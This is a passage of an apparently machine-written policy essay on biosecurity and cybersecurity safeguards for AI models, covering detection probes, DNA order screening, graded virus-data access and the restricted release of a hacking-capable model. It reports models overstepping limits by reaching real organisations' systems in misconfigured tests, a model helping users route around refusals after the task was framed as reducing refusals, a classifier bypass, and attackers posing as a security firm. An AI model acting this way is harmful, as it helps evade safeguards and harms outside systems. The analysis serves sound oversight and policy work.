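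Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, thinks the classifier is largely for show. The institute summarises her argument as follows: a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The same reasoning supports data filtering, and it is strongest for the secrets themselves. A model without them could still help by explaining and combining public information or doing ordinary engineering calculations, and a classifier can alert the company to someone seeking such help.

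### Probes depend on the main model

With a separate classifier, a developer can keep weapons knowledge out of the public model and still give it to the detector. A probe doesn't allow this, because it depends on what the public model has learned.

Developers have strong reasons to use probes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

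Researchers who study probes often assume that the model already has the relevant knowledge. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They kept only cases in which the model had the knowledge to answer correctly, so that the probe would detect a property of the model rather than a gap in its knowledge. Under that condition, one to ten examples of the rare class could be enough to train a useful probe, if there were also many ordinary examples. Probes on larger models often needed fewer examples of the rare class.

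This would be convenient for weapons, where examples are scarce and dangerous to keep. But spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, and their result does not cover subjects that barely appear in the model's training data.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. A probe trained on the base model stayed about as accurate after developers had turned that model into a chat assistant or a reasoning model. The model must therefore have learned much of the distinction between harmful requests and others before the later training, which makes it more likely that filtering the pretraining data would affect that distinction.

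The same study found that the probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. They picked up more than a request's wording, but only to some extent. The best threshold also changed from one set of requests to another, so a developer can't assume that a published error rate will hold for its own users.

#### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a test of weapons probes on a language model trained without weapons-related text. The existing measurements come from other subjects, and their results are mixed.

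Training on toxic text made toxicity probes slightly more accurate, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports the same result on a second collection of online comments. In the medical experiments, filtering mainly affected finer distinctions.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a probe on Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data, still found a signal related to how virulent a virus is, with a correlation of up to 0.46. Filtering evidently leaves some information that a probe can detect, but this study tested the model's remaining ability, which is different from judging what a user wants.

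Anthropic's two-stage design suggests how a developer might compensate for a weaker probe. In the month of live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the second classifier. The probe can be imprecise because nobody is refused at that stage. If filtering the training data made it pass on twice as many conversations, the main consequence would be a higher computing bill, and a separate classifier with more knowledge could make the fine distinctions.

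This has two difficulties. A dangerous conversation that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier. And in Anthropic's system the probe counts for slightly more than half of the final score, so a developer with a filtered model would probably have to give the probe less weight. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would make it easy to get a first measurement of how much weaker a filtered model's probe would be.

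#### What a separate detector gains from specialist text

There is some evidence that relevant background knowledge helps separate detectors. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on requests to design proteins resembling toxins and found general-purpose safety filters largely inadequate for this subject. They then fine-tuned a small language model, pretrained on biomedical papers, to screen the requests. With this detector, no more than 0.5 per cent of requests to any model produced a plausible sequence that software predicted to be toxic, compared with 50.7 per cent for the worst model without it.

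The detector had two advantages over the general filters, biomedical pretraining and fine-tuning on this kind of request, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If the pretraining helped, it did so using ordinary published biomedicine, which a developer could give a detector without adding any weapons protocols.

Judging a model's output is harder than judging the request. Quan and colleagues also asked general language models to assess the protein sequences, and the best model recognised only 17.5 per cent of those that the biological software had flagged. General models process a protein as a long string of letters, so a detector that has to judge one probably needs specialised software as well as training on more text.

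### Five biologists and one classifier

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five biology cases show how the classifiers performed against people with expertise. The company withheld the names of countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

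| Who | Kind of project | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists using an unauthorised platform, for work planned at a military institute | Grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya virus | The classifier blocked them |
| A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve | Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Only the weakest Claude models helped, over several weeks |
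| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| A researcher with state support | Catalogue and computer design of venom molecules, mainly for medicines | Largely unhindered |
| A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins | Largely unhindered |

Anthropic banned the accounts it found. In the chikungunya case, it also informed other AI companies and government authorities, and worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic. The people behind the platform returned within days. They changed their software to send biology requests to other companies' models, which were less strict. Claude wrote much of that code because they had described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude later helped edit papers from the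 same research, and these papers described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms than before.

In an article on the report, Gounder refers to five blocked chats, but according to Anthropic, the classifier fully blocked only the original chikungunya requests. In the bird flu case, it protected the stronger models, and the researcher turned to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical.

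The classifier's rules allowed the other three projects. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects involved experts working on new molecules or on weakening a virus. The classifier allowed the smallpox-related application because it proposed removing a gene to make a virus less harmful. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect.

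These five are the most notable cases the company chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how many harmful conversations the classifiers miss. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

#### Purpose and topic

Gregory Koblentz, who had criticised the horsepox paper, thought the cases showed less than they seemed to. He told Gounder that all the pathogens involved are current threats to public health somewhere, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". Research at a military institute doesn't imply a weapons programme either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

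The false identities and hidden connections look more suspicious, and Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists in a blocked country may simply want the best tools for their work. To tell the difference, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme, none of which is in the text of a request.

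Anthropic similarly concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so it cannot allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones. It now argues that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, supported by information about accounts and institutions and by keeping enough data to investigate misuse.

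Tom Inglesby, another critic of the horsepox paper, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and disclosing them publicly. But he objected that "those efforts were voluntary", and that no US government policy requires developers to have frontier models evaluated for such risks. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for threats to national security. The chikungunya case supports him, because once a rival's model answers requests that Claude refuses, a better classifier at Anthropic mainly changes which company users go to.

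#### The knowledge these cases called for

For the first two projects, the classifier had to recognise a dangerous kind of research on a dangerous kind of virus, and it did. This takes a fair amount of biology, because a detector has to follow a grant application and understand what the experiments are meant to achieve, even when the wording is mild. Published virology, clear rules and artificial examples appear to be enough, and a developer can add them to a detector without adding anything to the public model.

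More knowledge of biology might also have helped a detector assess the smallpox-related application, because research on weakening a virus also reveals what makes it strong. But Anthropic understood this when it examined the case, and that did not settle what to do. Much vaccine research has the same property, and a classifier that blocked all of it would block too much, as Fable 5 did at first.

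The most telling facts about the last two projects were that one researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in official progress reports, and that both accounts came from places where Anthropic does not offer its service. An investigator who had never studied toxins could have seen that these facts needed explaining. Even a model trained on every toxicology paper could have missed the problem if it read the design requests one by one.

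## DNA order screening and graded access to biological data

Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that it can't judge highly technical requests from their text alone. Companies that make DNA to order have checked the request and the customer for more than fifteen years. Their software needs a list of dangerous sequences, and a 2025 study of the software's weaknesses led to a new way to share hazardous research data. A 2026 proposal would put similar controls on new virus data before AI developers can train on it.

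### How companies check an order

A scientist who wants to study a protein can send a genetic sequence to a DNA synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making the DNA, the company uses software that compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether their stated purpose is plausible. A vaccine laboratory may therefore get a piece of a dangerous virus that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger.

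Governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and toxins but don't organise them by genetic sequence, according to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with more than 40 members, therefore maintains a shared sequence database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to agree with outside experts on which sequences screening software should catch.

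A checker that works by comparison needs a copy of the hazardous material. Anthropic could build its nuclear classifier from a list of warning signs because the classifier screens what people say, whereas a DNA company has to screen the product itself. The sequences only need to be in the company's database, so no general-purpose AI model has to learn them, and customers never see the list. Many of the sequences are already public, and, as with Esvelt's proposed database, the more sensitive part is the experts' judgement about which ones matter.

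Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a test of four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, including many from harmless relatives of controlled pathogens. The systems agreed on just over 80 per cent, but at least one system classified the remaining sequences, roughly 200,000, differently. The researchers then worked with companies and other experts on common rules for settling such cases.

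The tools did better on a baseline test from the US standards agency, NIST, where each caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* attributes many of the remaining disagreements to different definitions of a dangerous sequence.

### A weakness its discoverers kept quiet

In autumn 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, discovered that screening tools missed some proteins that AI had redesigned. Software developers then improved the tools, and Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results on 2 October 2025 in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*). Before publication, the team had to decide whom to tell and how much to publish.

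Horvitz and Wittmann first approached the leaders of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, who agreed to test their own systems. They also showed an early paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to their workshop and warned them against distributing it.

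The team then followed the computer security custom of keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix. They worked confidentially for ten months with manufacturers, software developers and biosecurity organisations, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. In July 2024 they told the IGSC's members about the weakness and the fix at the same time. The first public version of the paper appeared in December.

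Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening platforms had a software fix within a week or two, but that the team spent another year and a half or more working out what to publish. Some experts they consulted thought that nobody should ever share such information, and others thought that nobody could build defences without it. The journal's reviewers later asked for some of the details the team had left out of the paper.

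For each piece of information, the researchers asked what someone could do with it and how much it would add to what public tools already allowed. As a result, they put back a lot that they had left out of the December version. They still withheld the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the screening tools had caught, and the software for repeating the work.

Researchers can apply for this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. They give their identity, affiliation and reason for wanting it, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a good reason should get access, and that IBBIS will give rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. The committee can release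 material to everyone once the risk has fallen. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running, with a plan for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

Unlike the officials who handled the bird flu papers, Wittmann and colleagues had a system for vetted access ready when they published. Their problem was also easier, because a few dozen companies could fix most of it by updating their software, after which the findings were less useful to an attacker. No similar update could protect the world's population from a new flu virus. The withheld screening data is also needed only by a small group of specialists, whereas flu laboratories in many countries had a use for the H5N1 details. The IBBIS scheme is therefore a good model for handling flaws that a few defenders can fix, but a less certain one for knowledge about viruses.

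The fix won't last forever either. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the IGSC, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the study came out. He would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

### The law on screening

Alexanian argues that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Screening DNA orders can therefore stop a customer whether the help came from an unfiltered chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Wittmann prefers such safeguards to restrictions on the models, because the same design tools serve good and bad purposes.

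Buyers can avoid this protection by going to a company that doesn't screen. The IGSC's members have screened voluntarily since 2009. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades in which the US government offered only occasional guidance and had no way to enforce it. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, which also suspended gain-of-function funding, called for stronger enforcement and wider coverage. In October 2025, Diggans said the government was still rewriting the framework. Conditions on federal funding also don't cover private buyers, just as the dual-use rules didn't cover the privately funded horsepox project.

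In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), an open letter asking Congress for a law that would cover everyone. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, counted 69 signatories in the first week. They include Horvitz, Diggans and several scientists from the horsepox dispute, among them Inglesby, Esvelt and Endy.

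The signatories want the law to require companies that sell DNA, and companies that sell the machines for making it, to check sequences and customers. DNA suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an order that got past screening. The signatories call the evidence on what AI means for biological threats today "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening is decades old and doesn't depend on any view of AI.

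Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Large DNA companies already pay for screening, and a law would make their cheaper competitors pay too. The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, and they made no commitments in the letter about their own models or training data. Neither point makes the request a bad one, and the companies that would have to obey the law are well placed to know what it would cost.

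NSCEB reported in June that bipartisan bills were advancing in both chambers. Later that month Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter in which he raised the issue with the White House science office and quoted the signatories' warning. In mid-August a Harvard report was still urging the government to make screening mandatory.

### Five levels for virus data

Screening comes near the end of the process, when someone already has a design and wants the DNA. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes earlier controls, on the data from which a model learns about viruses. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of such controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The proposal, which also appeared in *Science* in February 2026, sorts data into five Biosecurity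 Data Levels.

| Level | What it covers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Anyone |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users who accept managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
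| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

The levels rise with how directly the data connects a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs this "functional" data to predict, for instance, which changes would make a virus spread faster, because bodies are too complicated to predict this from sequences alone. They concede that some models already make useful predictions from sequences. If larger models can do this well, controls on functional data will protect less than Bloomfield and colleagues hope, and they would have to revise the levels.

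Their evidence comes mainly from the filtered models ESM3-open and Evo 2, and some of them also ran the experiment that partly reversed Evo 2's filter. That reversal needed viral data, so releasing a filtered model's weights is less risky if outsiders can't get such data.

The rules would apply only to new data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share of biological data at about 1 per cent. The burden would fall almost entirely on virologists, for whom the restricted data could be most of what they work with.

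#### Who would hold the data

At the lower levels, approved users could download data, and the provider would watch for suspicious patterns such as a surge in downloads. Data at levels 3 and 4 would stay inside what Bloomfield and colleagues call trusted research environments. A researcher sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England.

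An AI developer who wanted to use the most hazardous data would have to train the model inside such an environment. The developer could not take the model's weights out, since they would contain much of what the model had learned from the data. For other models, the operator could require safety tests and an agreement on safeguards before release. Existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, so someone would have to build special computing clusters or rent capacity from the big cloud companies.

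A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal. Unlike the government's gain-of-function policy of July 2026, these rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories.

Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules, and they criticise earlier dual-use policies as vague for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They leave the hardest part of the job to the board, which must turn these definitions into lists of virus families, types of data and quantities.

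### Objections to restricting data

The most serious objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the proposal, considers what would have happened had it been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus entered human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine designs, all before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4, and as the levels stand, even the genome would have belonged in level 1.

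Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But, as the post points out, a committee would have to recognise the outbreak as significant before anyone knew how far it would spread. An automatic exemption would be safer. Data on a newly discovered virus in human patients could be open from the start, with the board able to restrict later work. This would release some hazardous data that nobody could take back, but a delay of even a few weeks at the start of a pandemic could lead to many deaths.

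Ordinary delays would also matter. Committees at the National Institutes of Health that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this experience and propose deadlines and appeals because of it. They also expect researchers to benefit somewhat, because common standards would make scattered data easier to use. Judd (2026) makes a similar case for managed access in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describing American biological data as rich but locked up in separate collections that don't work together.

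Access would probably be unequal. A scientist at a famous university can prove her identity more easily than one at a small institute abroad, and secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive. Under the proposal, Congress would pay to build a shared platform, and user fees would cover part of its running costs. That would help small American laboratories but do little for poorer countries, where a new virus may well appear first.

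Academic career incentives are a further obstacle to restricting access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching checks for the tools themselves, with stricter verification for riskier ones. The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, responded in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities have only recently learned to reward scientists for publishing code and model weights. Few universities would give the same credit for a restricted release, and someone would have to keep paying to host it.

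The rules would do little at first because they exclude data that is already public, which "can't be recalled" (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). They would become more useful as laboratories produced larger and more informative datasets, provided that models learned more from these than from the old ones.

The rules would also apply only in the countries that adopt them. If one country with good laboratories keeps publishing, developers everywhere can train on what it publishes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the system can last only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar. They are hopeful because no country gains from the spread of these abilities and because scientists agreed on common rules for sharing data in the Human Genome Project. But countries that shared data in that project got everyone else's in return, whereas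 a country that restricts its data gives something up and gets little for it unless the others do the same.

### The Belfer Center's version

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), an August report for Harvard's Belfer Center, covers both approaches. It recommends compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, with checks on buyers of desktop synthesis machines. It also recommends that screeners judge sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. That should catch more dangerous orders, but screeners would need to know more about what makes a sequence dangerous, and so would have more sensitive knowledge to protect.

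Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a dedicated federal office to oversee access to biological data, with tighter controls on the most sensitive collections. This is similar to the Pathogen Data Board, though Bloomfield and colleagues put more emphasis on independence from the agencies that fund research. The Belfer report also calls for a public-private institute that would use biological data and its own computing power to build advanced models for defence. The institute would give vetted scientists somewhere to use restricted data, but it would also be an attractive target for theft.

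In addition to the data levels, the report would require AI developers to be more open about the biological data they train on. Controls on new data don't apply to the papers and sequences that developers have already collected. Outsiders depend on developers to disclose what those collections contain, and developers have so far disclosed very little.

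## Cyberattack skills and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Controls on virus data are based on the assumption that a dangerous ability comes from identifiable data. Anthropic traced Mythos's cyberattack skills to ordinary progress in programming and reasoning, so a data filter would have little to remove.

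### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't want, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate abilities and notes that an attacker needs both. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to know what to fix, and they often need some skill at developing exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious.

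Vaccine research and weapons research also share a lot of knowledge, but they end in different products. In computer security, a defender's finished report on a flaw contains much of what an attacker would want to know. This is tolerable because the software's maker can usually send every user a fix, which nobody can do for a new biological virus. Wittmann and colleagues could publish the weakness in DNA screening for the same reason.

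Security researchers therefore routinely publish the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the restricted release, describes the usual convention: whoever finds a flaw makes it public after 90 days or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix. Only the date of publication is in question, whereas the bird flu board spent months deciding whether journals should print two papers' methods at all. Decades of this practice have filled the web with detailed accounts of old flaws, which programmers read to avoid repeating them.

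Trial and error is also much easier with software. A model can test an idea about a program by running the program as many times as needed. Someone who gets an idea about a virus from a chatbot still needs a laboratory and practical skill to test it.

### Where the ability came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cyberattack skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision, which they say also make the model much better at fixing flaws.

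Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When tested on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

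Outsiders largely confirmed the jump. The UK's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It noted that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Epoch AI concluded from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

Anthropic's statement is the only evidence for the cause, though. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the next version, Mythos 5, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. A company can also train a model on a great deal of writing about hacking without explicitly training it to hack. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in the Linux operating system, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs published by others. The model had evidently been trained on specialist security writing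 and retained some of it.

The team preferred to test the model on previously undiscovered flaws, because it couldn't have memorised the answers. It found thousands that it rated as serious, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Familiarity with the general kinds of mistakes programmers make probably still helped. Carlini and colleagues credit models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" as well as intelligence and thoroughness.

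### Attempts to hold the ability back

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out later that April. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it had tried to reduce the model's hacking ability without reducing its other abilities. The announcement did not explain how it had tried to do this.

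It is unclear whether the effort worked. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarises Anthropic's tests as showing that Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at cybersecurity. A successful effort would produce this result, but an ordinary upgrade might too, because Opus 4.6 had almost never managed a working exploit and a moderately better model might also fail nearly every time. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort.

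Anthropic described a simpler approach for the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company "intentionally avoided" training them on cyber tasks. This probably refers to later training, in which a model practises on tasks, and not to the pretraining text. The system card for Opus 5 mentions data filtering only in the general terms Anthropic uses for its other models.

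Opus 5 became much better at hacking anyway. The table shows results Anthropic published in July 2026 from tests it ran with the safeguards turned off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
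| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when training both Opus models, yet the later one produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits as the earlier one. The less capable Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also did not optimise for cybersecurity, completed only 3.3 per cent of the simulated attacks. Both results are consistent with hacking ability rising with general ability.

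The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is more encouraging. Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many targets but turned far fewer of them into exploits, which is roughly what a developer who wants to help defenders would choose. Mythos 5 may be better at exploits simply because it is the stronger model, rather than because Opus 5 lacked practice. Anthropic says that it didn't explicitly train the first Mythos model to hack either.

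The gap also nearly disappeared in the AI Security Institute's tests of simulated network attacks. The institute judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside. That version succeeded in eight of ten attempts at one simulation. The simulated networks had common weaknesses such as outdated software, so an attacker could get far without a sophisticated new exploit. They also had no staff trying to stop the attack, which made the test easier than a real break-in.

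Anthropic has tried to reduce hacking ability directly in one model and to avoid adding to it in two others. The direct reduction has no clear measured effect, and the attempt to avoid adding to the ability did not prevent a large increase.

### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

Anthropic (2026) announced the restricted release, called Project Glasswing, on 7 April with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The first group grew to about 50 organisations, which were to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet the company's conditions (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

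In its May progress report, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. In June it released one, Fable 5, which was Mythos 5 with classifiers that intercepted requests about hacking and several other subjects, including biology.

Someone soon found a way past them. The discovery prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

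In August the company began offering the model's skills in a narrower form. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* explains that people still have to approve any change to the code. This is a useful variation on managed access, because customers get the model's findings about their own software but can't ask it for anything else.

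Access widened again when Anthropic released the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Any organisation that does beneficial security work can now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable also blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong.

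#### Where the classifiers draw the line

The classifiers have to tell defenders from attackers, even though both ask similar questions. With Opus 5, Anthropic lets any user look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but the classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the versions that computers run. The reasoning is that people who maintain a program have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The classifiers also block requests to write exploits or break into networks.

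A rule like this is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on anyone's stated purpose. Anthropic expected the Opus 5 classifiers to trigger about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5. But anyone can get the source code of open-source software, so attackers and maintainers get the same help under the rule with some of the most widely used programs. The rule also blocks security staff who need to check a product they bought.

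The verification programme lets people like them apply to use Opus 5 with fewer blocks for work such as hunting for security flaws in return for rewards. Businesses can also apply to use it for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its own systems.

The Next Web (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also checks who security teams are before giving them access to these capabilities. Both companies thus leave the ability in the model and check the customer. This works better than judging the text of a request alone, but it relies heavily on the checks. An impostor who passes them gets a more helpful model than an ordinary user does, and a small team with no company behind it may have trouble proving that it is honest.

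### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

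Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures show what happened after the model reported a serious flaw.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
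| Fixed | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, a good record for an automated tool. The severity ratings were less reliable. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but in the larger May sample they confirmed only 62 per cent of the flaws as high or critical.

The most important figure is the number of fixes. Maintainers had fixed only 14 per cent of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had passed on 175 of these unchecked, because maintainers had asked for reports without waiting. Many of the reports were recent, and the true share was probably higher because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded. Some asked it to slow down.

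Businesses with paid staff did better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a less capable model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Open-source projects are short of people, so a stronger model mostly adds to their backlog unless it also does some of their work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The Next Web objected that "credits are not maintainers." The fund pays out in credits for using the model, which help only projects that already have someone to run it.

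#### Attacks and accidents

Attackers were using Claude before Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Recognising hacking is not enough in a case like this, because a real security firm could have made many of the same requests.

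Testing how well a model can hack also carries risk, because the developer has to let it try and mistakes can harm outsiders. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly. When Anthropic later raised its risk rating for the Fable and Mythos 5.1 models, it cited greater uncertainty after such incidents.

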